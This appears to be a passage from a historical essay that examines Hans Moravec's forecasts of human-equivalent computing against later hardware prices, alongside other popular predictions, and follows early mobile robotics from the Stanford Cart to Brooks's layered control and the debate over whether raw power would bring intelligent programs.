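Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, started from the most expensive computers instead of the cheapest. A $10 million scientific machine had the power of about 100 PDP-10s, so matching a brain would take ten thousand of them and cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". This time he left out the hundredfold drop and assumed that prices would fall at the normal rate for 20 years. That would cut the cost by a factor of 10,000, so a machine powerful enough for human equivalence would cost $10 million by the start of the 21st century.

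By this calculation, a PDP-10's worth of computing cost $100,000, a hundred times as much as in the raw-power essay. That difference alone accounts for ten years. In the 1978 version of his other essay, Moravec still predicted that the gap would close in ten years, so he was circulating two price forecasts at the same time.

He thought special circuits could reduce the cost further. Hughes, an electronics company, had built a chip that located edges in television pictures a hundred times faster than typical programs. He expected more circuits of this kind to bring the cost of a human-equivalent machine down to a year's salary within twenty years.

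In the same essay, Moravec predicts truly smart machines by 2010, a date he based on an analogy with evolution rather than on prices. He noted that about 300 million years passed between the first neurons and worms, a similar period between worms and simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years between those vertebrates and people. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so another thirty years gives 2010. Moravec already knew how evolution had turned out when he chose these milestones, and "semi-intelligent" is vague enough to fit several decades. The analogy did allow time for programming, which he admitted was controversial. He expected the hardware to be cheap about ten years before the machines became smart.

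### The later dates

| Written | What Moravec expected | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The power of a million PDP-10s for $1 million | About 1986 | Price curve, with a hundredfold fall in the first five years |
| 1978 | The same power for $10 million | By the 21st century | Tenfold fall every five years |
| 1978 | Truly smart machines | 2010 | Analogy with evolution |
| 1988 | Human equivalence, needing at least 10 trillion operations per second | Within forty years | Long-run growth in computing power |
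| 1998 | 100 trillion operations per second for about $1,000 | The 2020s | Price curve, with an accelerating fall |

The forty-year forecast in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) was for machines that could match people in perception and action, not only in reasoning. For the hardware alone, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the second target differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

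Ten years later, Moravec distinguished more clearly between hardware and intelligence. In *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted human-level intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. In the paper of the same year, he predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, which left a decade or more to develop everything else.

### Why the dates moved

The change came partly from a different idea of who would pay. In his 2004 account, Moravec recalled that he had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which could reach a trillion operations per second in about ten years for a few billion dollars. (The 1976 essay had put the price of the same power at a million dollars.) By the end of the 1970s he could see that no government would fund such a project. He then thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the necessary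 supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he asked when an ordinary computer would be that powerful.

If the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every five years, a buyer with $1,000 has to wait 20 years longer than a buyer with $10 million for the same power. In 1998 Moravec gave an economic reason for basing the prediction on the smaller sum. He argued that the largest machines could do scientific calculations that nothing else could, so nobody would use one to imitate a person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, with brains priced at about $1,000.

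Meanwhile, the machines in AI laboratories were getting cheaper but not faster. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec traced the decline in what researchers could spend on a computer, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Each provided roughly 1 MIPS. Falling prices let many more people have a computer, but an individual program had no more power. Moravec told Hanson that, besides tight budgets, a minor reason power had not grown was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more was unnecessary.

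A price curve shows how much computing a dollar buys, but the 1976 forecast also depended on someone continuing to spend the money. The computing power available to AI programs started to rise only around 1990, when the price of a researcher's computer stopped falling. By Moravec's figures, that power reached 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

His estimate of the brain also rose tenfold in 1988 and tenfold again in 1998. At the old rate, each increase would have delayed the hardware by five years. In 1998 he still expected a $1,000 machine by about 2030, because he now believed the price of computing was falling faster. The amount of computing available for a given price had doubled every two years from the Second World War until 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, so a tenfold gain took about six and a half years at first, then five, then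 a little over three.

By these figures, the 1976 calculation also overstated how fast computing had been getting cheaper. Its "normal" rate of tenfold every five years matches the pace Moravec later found for the 1980s, but he found a slower pace for the decades before 1976. He had worked mainly from transistor prices, which had fallen faster than the price of computing.

Moravec's 1998 forecast of the 2020s could hold even if progress slowed somewhat. A personal computer in 1997 provided about 100 MIPS, and at one doubling a year it would take 20 years, until 2017, to reach 100 million MIPS. Those computers cost a few thousand dollars, so getting the same power for $1,000 would take another year or two.

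The obvious danger was that prices would stop falling. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, engineers published many articles arguing that the limit was near. Progress sped up instead. By 1996 similar articles were appearing about details of 0.1 micrometres and factories that cost a billion dollars, and Moravec thought they would prove just as wrong. The earlier error was weak evidence that the new warnings were mistaken. His better argument was that semiconductor companies already had working prototypes that could extend existing techniques for another decade. Beyond that, he hoped for components that use the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller.

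In 1976, Moravec expected the hardware for a human-level machine in about ten years. In 1988, he expected a machine cheap enough to be a personal computer in about forty years, and in 1998 he expected one in about thirty. His target date stayed near 2030 after he stopped counting on special funding, so his forecasts don't fit some critics' complaint that human-level machines are always twenty years away.

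### What McCarthy accepted

John McCarthy did not dispute the price curve. He reviewed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. His notes for *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986) call the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate"; in the letter itself he more politely called them "rather well known material". He objected more to the ideas for building extremely small computers, which he thought involved wishful thinking that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge.

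By the end of 1986, McCarthy, a leading opponent of the hardware argument, regarded the forecasts of computer power as common knowledge. He could accept them because he thought the obstacle to AI was a lack of ideas. On that view, the date when a machine will reach 10 trillion operations per second is almost no help in predicting when it will think.

### Popular forecasts

Other writers brought similar predictions to a much larger public, usually with less arithmetic. Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in *Time* magazine that computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he expected a sixth generation of computers to begin to match the compactness and reasoning power of the human brain in the 1990s, about 15 years away. At his own rate, computers would become only about 75 times more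 powerful in 15 years, and closing Moravec's millionfold gap would take 48. Jastrow could be right about the 1990s only if computers were already much closer to the brain than Moravec believed.

Jastrow developed the idea in his book *The Enchanted Loom*. He argued that size had been the obstacle, since a vacuum-tube computer with as many parts as a brain would have been larger than a city, and that miniaturization was removing this obstacle. A palaeontologist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982 found this "conceivably correct in outline". The reviewer was much less impressed by Jastrow's claim that evolution had always been heading towards greater intelligence and would continue through machines. He objected that most animals are insects, which have flourished without getting cleverer, and that "a biological past is no sure guide to a technological future".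 The same objection applies to Moravec's date of 2010.

Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, was more cautious about machine intelligence than Jastrow. Evans predicted "substantial and dramatic advances" in AI by 2000, according to *The Mighty Micro* (Dunham, 2017), an article named after his book. He also expected printed books and physical money to have almost disappeared by then, though he allowed that the changes he foresaw might take a decade or so longer. His AI prediction is too vague to compare with a price curve.

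In *Predictions on our computerized future*, the home-computer maker Clive Sinclair (1984) thought engineers could assemble a machine as complex as the brain in perhaps 10 or 20 years. He put the brain at ten billion cells with a thousand connections each. Making the machine intelligent might then take a long time, because someone would have to find the right software or change the machine's design. He still expected machines to rival people within decades.

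The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much bolder hardware forecast in the early 1990s. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he predicted that a personal computer built as an artificial neural network would match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each one would both double every 18 months. Power would therefore quadruple in that time and grow about a thousandfold in seven and a half years, compared with about thirtyfold at Moravec's normal rate. In 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was slightly slower than the personal computer Kurzweil had predicted.

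### The forecasts against actual prices

In 1976, Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy the power of a million PDP-10s in the mid-1980s. According to his own later figures, a workstation about as fast as one PDP-10 cost $10,000 at that time. A million of them would have cost $10 billion, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

Moravec's forecast for the start of the 21st century was much more accurate. In 1998 the most powerful experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. That is roughly $10 million per million MIPS, as he had predicted twenty years earlier. He had started from the price of real supercomputers and assumed that prices would fall no faster than usual.

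The supercomputer forecast in *Mind Children* came true early. Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The machine ran at over 10 trillion operations per second, his 1988 estimate for a brain. That is about $600,000 per trillion operations per second, so the million-dollar machine of the 1976 forecast had also become possible, at most 18 years late. But researchers did not use such machines to control robots. Moravec's company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that navigated by sight with about a billion operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the Virginia Tech machine's speed.

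In personal computers, the power came from graphics chips, which Moravec had not relied on. In the 1998 exchange that Hanson opened, the engineer Dan Clemmensen objected that Moravec had considered only general-purpose computers. Clemmensen guessed that 256 reprogrammable chips at $20 each could reproduce the chess machine Deep Blue for less than $6,000. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available, although by Moravec's figures Deep Blue had only a thirtieth of the brain's power. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as graphics chips, sometimes helped, but he thought the advantage might be fleeting because ordinary processors tended to catch up.

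Graphics chips kept their advantage. They perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. Nvidia, the largest maker, launched the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti in March 2017 at $699 and rated it at about 11 trillion operations per second. In January 2025 it launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, rated at about 105 trillion. That price is close to $1,000 in 1998 money, not counting the computer needed to run the card. By these ratings, ten trillion operations per second became affordable more than a decade before the 2030 date in *Mind Children*, and 100 trillion became affordable in the decade that Moravec predicted in 1998. Reaching Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain would take ten of the newer cards, at about $20,000.

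### Why MIPS and FLOPs are hard to compare

This result counts each arithmetic operation as one instruction, which makes modern chips look faster than they are in practice. Anders Sandberg had already warned in the exchange with Hanson that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the design of the processor. Moravec replied that he took his recent figures from standard sets of tests, which exercise memory as well as calculation and usually agree within a factor of two. Nvidia's ratings are theoretical maximums, reached only when every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. A program that often waits for data or branches between different steps runs much more slowly.

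In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to run his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the processors spent so much time passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

Modern ratings also depend on how precisely the chip represents each number. Scientific calculations generally use 64 bits per number, graphics use 32, and neural networks often use 16 or fewer. A chip can do many more operations per second at lower precision. Nvidia rated its V100 processor of 2017 at 7.8 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 15.7 trillion with 32-bit numbers, and 125 trillion for the 16-bit multiplications used in neural networks. By Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations per second for a human brain, the V100 has about a thirteenth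 of a brain's power at 64 bits and slightly more than a whole brain's at 16 bits.

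## Building humanlike robots from better sensors, motors and computers

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a body to do a person's physical work. Alan Turing considered how to supply one in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 paper that was not published until long after his death. He reasoned that engineers could already imitate any small part of a man, so they might try to replace all of him. The parts would include television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms" (a servo is a motor that uses feedback to correct its own position). The computer would be immense, so it would control the body from a distance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this describes fairly precisely what dozens of research laboratories later built.

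Turing advised against starting with a humanlike robot. Brooks (1991) recounts in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Turing called building one a tremendous undertaking and noted that the finished machine would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing preferred games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. In 1950 he proposed two routes to a thinking machine: programming abstract activities such as chess, or giving a computer the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English. Brooks complained that AI had followed the first and almost entirely ignored the second.

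### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart, the robot vehicle that Moravec programmed in the 1970s, was close to Turing's design. It was a wheeled platform about a metre square, with a television camera that broadcast pictures to a large computer, which sent driving commands back by radio. Stanford engineers had built it in the early 1960s for NASA, to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon despite a two-and-a-half-second signal delay. The AI laboratory got it for free, without its electronics.

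Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, described how the finished program drove the Cart through a cluttered room. It repeated the same cycle until the Cart reached its destination:

1. The camera slides along a 52-centimetre track and takes nine pictures at equal intervals.
2. The program picks about 30 distinctive spots in the middle picture, such as sharp corners, and searches for the same spots in the other eight.
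3. Nearby objects shift more between pictures than distant ones. The nine pictures form 36 pairs, and each pair gives an estimate of a spot's distance. Correct matches agree with one another and false ones scatter, so the program accepts the distance on which the estimates cluster, or drops the spot if they don't cluster enough.
4. The program marks the obstacles as circles on a floor plan and finds the shortest path between them, like a string pulled tight.
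5. The Cart drives about three-quarters of a metre along the path and stops. Its motors are accurate only to about 20 percent, so the program uses the next set of pictures to work out how far it really moved.

Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes on a KL10, the faster model of the PDP-10. The Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour, so a 20-metre course took about five hours. Indoors it found its way around a chair, a cardboard tree and a large cardboard icosahedron. Outdoors it lost track of its own position and hit an obstacle. The program never missed a chair in the test runs, but it missed clean white cardboard about half the time because a blank surface had no spots to match. The program also relied on the edges of shadows, which moved by up to half a metre while it calculated.

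The shadows are the most direct example of how a slow computer could make a robot fail. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec recalled more general reasons for blaming the computers. On a 1-MIPS machine, a single picture filled the memory, scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours. Colleagues who wrote reasoning and game-playing programs reached modest human performance on the same machines, so they had less reason to think the machines were slow.

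But a faster computer would not have solved all of the Cart's problems. In each 15-minute move, the program spent about five minutes taking nine pictures, five matching spots, and five on the map, the path and diagrams of its own workings. Faulty electronics often garbled the pictures, so the program had to capture 30 raw images and compare them to make one good picture. Even if matching and planning had taken no time, each move would still have taken about five minutes. Moravec named too little computing power and a very crude robot as the main obstacles to extending the work.

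His biggest advance came from sliding the camera from side to side. Moravec's thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes an earlier program that judged distance from pictures taken as the Cart rolled forward. It miscalculated the Cart's movement 10 to 20 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, a trip of twenty moves would finish without one between 1 and 12 percent of the time. Moravec kept small lizards and noticed that they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He built the sliding mount to move the camera the same way, and the extra views made the measurements reliable.

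Many of the remaining failures were faults in the program. For example, when selecting reliable matches, the program did not use its prediction of how far the Cart should have moved. Adding the prediction removed almost all the position errors when Moravec reran the program on the outdoor pictures. This fix did not require a new computer, although a faster one might have exposed the mistake sooner.

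### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* describes how robotics lagged behind programs for reasoning. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s laboratories connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, but the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the machines available to move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

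Moravec expanded on his 1970s explanation that evolution had equipped people for seeing but not for algebra. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. We overlook how well we see and move because everyone can do it, and we didn't notice how badly we reason until we could compare ourselves with computers. He estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

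We can't infer how much computing a skill needs from its age alone. Animals have also controlled their breathing for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody thinks that takes much computing. Moravec's case that perception needs a lot of computing therefore rests less on evolution than on his estimate from the retina and the experience of people who tried to program robots, though evolution explains why they were surprised by how hard it was.

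### Retracing animal evolution

If perception and movement were the larger part of intelligence, it made sense to build them first. Moravec proposed a bottom-up route, adding abilities to robots a few at a time so that successive machines would resemble animals with increasingly complex nervous systems. He thought this would be faster than copying nervous systems directly, which required tedious study of living brains, or than conventional AI, which had captured perhaps a millionth of the problem.

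He insisted on mobile robots. In 1983 he argued that every animal with perception and behaviour comparable to a person's had ancestors that first became mobile. The octopus and squid, his earlier example of intelligence that evolved separately, fitted this pattern because they gave up life in the shell, while most molluscs stay in one place and have a few hundred neurons.

Moravec saw a similar effect in engineering when he moved to Carnegie Mellon University and began building the Cart's successor, the CMU Rover. His team first considered the languages for programming factory arms, which mostly follow instructions in a fixed order. But a roving robot keeps meeting events that its programmers did not expect, so the team chose separate processes that run at the same time and post messages for one another. For instance, a message from the touch sensors would give more computing time to the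 process that avoids collisions.

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* set out four generations of general-purpose robots. The table combines the dates he gave in 1991 with the computing power he assigned to the corresponding animals in 2000.

| Expected | Comparable animal | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | 5,000 MIPS | Finds and handles objects under a fixed program |
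| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in simulation |
| 2030–2040 | Human | 100 million MIPS | Reasons about its surroundings |

His example was a kitchen robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef. A first-generation robot would go on banging it until the owner found it another place to work or the manufacturer changed the program. A second-generation robot's program would assign numerical weights to alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right. A collision would lower the weights of recent choices and an efficiently finished job would raise them, so the robot would gradually change hands. A third-generation robot would make the same adjustments in a simulated kitchen before it started chopping. The simulation would also contain an orderly description of the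 scene, such as a knife lying on the counter, and a fourth-generation robot would add a program that could reason from that description.

The dates allow little extra time for difficulties with software. Moravec wrote in 1991 that computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold per decade. The generations in the table differ by factors of 20 to 50, so each gets roughly the time its hardware would need at that rate. But he knew that the simulators would be a huge undertaking. They would need to include what kitchen cupboards are likely to hold and how much force it takes to turn a tap, among many other things. In 2000 he expected the work to take thousands of programmers.

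He still thought the route required "no great theories or insights", because natural intelligence had evolved in small steps and engineers could take small steps too. Each robot would have to sell, just as each animal along the way had to survive, and profits from simple machines would pay for better ones.

### Brooks and layered control

Brooks took his doctorate at Stanford a year after Moravec and later led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He considered the Cart alongside two other early robots, Shakey in California and Hilare in Toulouse. All three used the most powerful computers available to their builders and worked in mostly motionless, specially prepared surroundings, yet they were extremely slow. Most of the computing went into perception and building a model of the world, which a planner then used to choose what to do. *On Three-Layer Architectures*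 (Gat, 1998) describes this division into sensing, planning and execution as the dominant view until Brooks challenged it in the mid-1980s.

Brooks proposed to do without the model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot could look again. He built control systems from layers, an approach he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. A higher layer can briefly block a lower layer's signal or replace it with one of its own, and the lower layer takes over again when the higher one stops sending.

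His first robot, Allen, had three layers, which he described in 1986. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and added the forces to get a direction. With this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. The second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and combined it with the push from obstacles. The third picked out distant places and steered toward them. It measured how far the wheels had turned and corrected the course when the lower layers had steered Allen around something.

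Allen ran on a separate computer, but Brooks then showed how little computing such a system needs. Tom and Jerry were toy cars with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within range. Their three-layer program, which made them avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred cycles per second.

A more ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its behaviours did not communicate directly with one another. The behaviour that recognized cans drove Herbert up to one and stopped. When the arm's controller detected that the wheels were still, the arm began to reach. The hand closed when an object broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that someone handed to it.

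Herbert is a useful comparison with the Cart. Once a second, a laser scanner gave it a depth image of 256 by 32 points, and four small processors could each run about 30 instructions per point. The total, about 1 million instructions per second, was close to Moravec's figure for a PDP-10, although instructions on these 8-bit processors did less work. Herbert could find cans in real time with this modest computing power partly because of Brooks's layers and partly because the laser measured distances that the Cart had to calculate from pictures.

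The tasks were also easy by Moravec's standards. In 2000 he discussed the "tortoises" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950, with two vacuum-tube amplifiers each. They circled a lighted hutch and went in to recharge when their batteries ran low. Moravec found them lifelike, but compared them to bacteria. By that comparison, Tom and Jerry show that lively behaviour can take little computing power, but not that a robot could cook or tidy a room using the same chip.

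### Where Moravec and Brooks differed

Brooks and Moravec agreed that intelligence should grow from the bottom up. In Brooks's version of the evolutionary argument, vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are "all rather simple" for a creature that can already move and react. He credited Moravec with arguing eloquently that mobility and sharp vision are necessary foundations for intelligence.

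Moravec and Brooks disagreed about what to add next. Moravec wanted richer maps, and in 2000 his laboratory needed 1,000 MIPS to build a detailed three-dimensional map from about one camera view per second. Brooks thought complete models were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. His group's robot Toto still built a map, recording each landmark as a small active process linked to its neighbours, and found its way by passing signals along the links. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* reported robots with plans, goals and learning but without the central models of traditional AI.

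Brooks and Moravec also gave conflicting accounts of the previous thirty years. Brooks thought faster computers had misled researchers, who felt they were making progress because they could search more possibilities every year. He thought a long freeze in computing power would have exposed the weakness of their methods. Moravec believed that such a freeze had happened between 1960 and 1990, and blamed it for the field's stagnation. Either bad methods or weak computers would explain slow progress on unchanged machines.

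Large language models learned to write fluently from text without being able to move, which counts against the part of Brooks's argument that suggests language requires a body. They also needed enormous amounts of computing, which fits poorly with Moravec's idea that recently evolved skills take machines little computation. His paradox holds up better for arithmetic and chess.

Critics at the time doubted that Brooks's methods would extend very far. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning if perception is tuned to the task, but argued that a creature without concepts eventually reaches a limit. *Intelligence without Robots*, written in reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and need less specialized skill. Brooks himself listed unsolved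 problems, including how to make more than a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to combine information from several senses. While these remained unsolved, he had not shown that organization could replace computing power in harder tasks.

### Whether better bodies would have been enough

Moravec had unintentionally tested the Cart's hardware in 1973. He used to drive it from his office, watching its camera picture on a monitor, and entertained visitors to a conference by steering it out of the laboratory, down narrow delivery ramps and onto the grass. Soon afterwards he misjudged the edge of a ramp by a few centimetres, and the Cart fell on its side and spilled battery acid into its electronics. But with a person in control, a crude platform and a single camera were enough for outings that no program of the time could have managed. Better sensors and motors would have helped the program, as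 the sliding camera did, but they could not have replaced the driver's processing power and knowledge of how to use it. The drives don't show how much each of these contributed.

Hans Moravec later applied the same reasoning to robots in general. In *The Universal Robot* he listed lighter batteries, stronger magnets and fibre composites that engineers could combine into a robot of roughly human size, weight, strength and endurance. A three-fingered hand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could already hold and turn bolts and eggs. By 2000 he thought that people could build bodies adequate for manual work, and that the missing part was the mind.

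The market for mobile robots partly supported his view. About ten thousand were at work worldwide in 2000, and the companies that made them were struggling or defunct. Many factories had wanted robots to carry goods or clean floors, but lost interest when they found that they needed an expensive programmer for every change of route. Customers also rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then wandered off or rolled over someone's foot. Moravec thought customers would accept a robot that went six months between mistakes. The robots' wheels and motors worked, and most of the problems were in perception and programming.

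Moravec's timetable allows a rough test of whether more computing power would be enough to produce humanlike robots. In 1991 he expected computers a thousand times as powerful as those on desks within a decade, and by 2000 high-end personal computers were reaching his target of a billion operations per second. He had by then raised the requirement for the first generation of robots to 5,000 MIPS, which personal computers also passed well before 2010. But nobody was selling the general-purpose robot he had imagined, able to clean a bathroom, weed a lawn and cook a meal from fresh ingredients. This is strong evidence against using the falling price of computing to predict when such robots will arrive, though Moravec may have set the requirement too low.

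Unlike wheels, robot hands may still lack necessary hardware, in particular adequate touch sensors. Moravec's plans for the first generation described cameras, lasers and sonar in detail, but for touch they mentioned little beyond contact sensors. In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from video of people at work, because video does not record what the hands feel.

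Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasized a different shortage in an article of the same year. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, but robots have no comparable body of data from which to learn movement. He wanted to use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to employ, so that they could collect data while they worked. This resembles Moravec's plan to let simple commercial robots pay for better ones. Researchers who believe in scaling expect robots to gain the missing skill from enough recorded demonstrations and large enough neural networks. In 1991, Moravec had listed neural nets as a fad, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic. Faster processors make it practical to train larger networks, but they don't provide a sense of touch or the missing movement data.

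## Whether faster machines would bring the missing programs

A fast computer in a working robot body still needs programs, and Moravec's last premise was that people would find them once they had the computing power to run them. McCarthy accepted the price curve but rejected this premise. Moravec had given four reasons for the premise in the raw-power essay: known brute-force methods needed only speed, faster machines would allow more experiments, clumsy early programs would help people write better ones, and the shortage of computing was distorting research.

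### What more power could do for a programmer

Some problems do need only speed. In the 1960s McCarthy's group at Stanford wrote a program for Kalah, a board game in which players move stones around a ring of pits. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that the group proved that the first player wins when each pit starts with three stones. Their programs' results suggested the same for four, five and six stones, but their computer, a PDP-1, was too weak to complete the proof.

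Kalah has a fixed list of legal moves and a clear test of who has won. It is also small. A speaker in an interview kept by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, observed that a fast and tireless machine can try every possibility, but that only certain problems are small enough for this. The reason is that the possibilities multiply. If each step of a plan offers b choices, a plan of n steps has bⁿ versions, and a computer a million times as fast can handle plans that are longer by

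log(1,000,000) / log b

steps. With two choices per step, that is 20 more steps. With ten choices, it is only six.

Moravec acknowledged in the same essay that the number of designs one must examine usually grows exponentially with the number of components, and he suggested designing in stages to avoid this. For a device with 20 components and ten choices for each, trying every combination takes 10²⁰ trials. Building it from four subassemblies of five components takes 4 × 10⁵ trials, plus perhaps 10⁴ more to fit the four together. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, but the search is feasible. He thought life had evolved this way, from amino acids through proteins and cells to organs.

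In this example, dividing the work reduces it by a factor of more than 200 trillion, far more than the gain from a millionfold faster computer. But the designer has to know where to divide the device and how to tell whether a subassembly is any good before the rest exists, and a faster computer doesn't supply that knowledge. For most of the problems on which AI was stuck in 1976, such as understanding a conversation, nobody knew what the subassemblies were.

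A better argument for faster machines is that they let researchers experiment more quickly. Moravec had described how slow runs kept him from trying promising ideas on the Stanford Cart. He wrote in 1978 that some of them would have stretched a typical run from hours to days or weeks. McCarthy had acted on a similar concern twenty years earlier. He told the Computer History Museum that he proposed time sharing because an AI researcher wants to sit at a terminal, see what the program does and make it better. He and Moravec agreed that quicker trials lead to better programs, but disagreed about how much researchers could achieve with them without new ideas.

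Faster computers also shorten a trial only when computing is the slow part. In *Robots That Rove* (1985), Moravec warned that programs for mobile robots are harder to get right than most, because the robot can search a diverse world for the one combination of circumstances that defeats the programmer's plan. The robot can search only as fast as it can drive, however fast its computer is.

Moravec's claim about clumsy programs was the most ambitious of the four. He expected the intermediate programs to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". The improvement would begin with compilers, which translate a program from a language convenient for people into instructions for the machine. An optimizing compiler also rearranges the program so that it runs faster. With enough computing power, it could turn a quickly written program into an efficient one and save human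 labour. Better algebra systems would also speed up theoretical work.

A compiler changes a program's speed but not its answers. Moravec himself estimated that convenient languages and interpreters together slow programs by a factor of about 100, so even a perfect compiler would gain only about that much. To become more intelligent by this process, a program would have to judge which changes make it more intelligent, and no compiler does that. Moravec came close to conceding the point in 2000, when he considered compilers that could turn a simulation of individual neurons into an efficient traditional program. He thought they would need superhuman, though perhaps narrow, mental power, because they would be solving the problem of AI by themselves.

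In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that the field had not reached the level at which this process could begin. Large language models now write working code, so AI programs do help to build other programs. These models arrived more than forty years after the raw-power essay, on computers whose power had grown by far more than the millionfold increase proposed in the essay.

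When Moravec wrote about the distortion of research, he was partly explaining why so few colleagues agreed with him. Early AI researchers had often suspected that their machines were much too small, and hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. By his account, computers then improved tenfold every five years, but the results were "embarrassingly sparse". He thought researchers had avoided the obvious conclusion out of wishful thinking and fear that funders might decide AI was impractical.

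He gave an example of the harm in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. Robotics groups had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Each took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers were as powerful and cost less. The effort was wasted, but these groups agreed with Moravec that vision needed more power. Researchers who followed McCarthy had no reason to build such machines.

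Moravec also complained that people were looking for efficient methods that might not exist. He called the search honourable but slow. It was less wasteful than it sounds, since an efficient method remains useful when computers get faster. Moravec wrote the Cart's program to compute only what it needed, for example, and its trick of comparing many views from a sliding camera would have worked just as well on a faster machine.

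### With enough power anything will fly

Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible. He called flying without enough power "heartbreakingly difficult" and gave as examples Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the attempts at human-powered flight in his own day.

Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-driven models for about a kilometre in 1896. His full-size aircraft of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, very powerful for its weight. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice. Nine days after the second failure, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew an aircraft of similar weight with an engine of about 12 horsepower. They had spent the preceding years testing small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and learning to steer and balance gliders.

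Moravec still listed human-powered flight among the discouraging cases in 1978, although it had succeeded between the two versions of his essay. In August 1977 Paul MacCready's *Gossamer Condor* flew a figure-eight course and won a prize first offered in 1959. Its pilot, a cyclist, could produce about a third of a horsepower. MacCready's team had built the aircraft so that they could repair it quickly after a crash, change something and try again.

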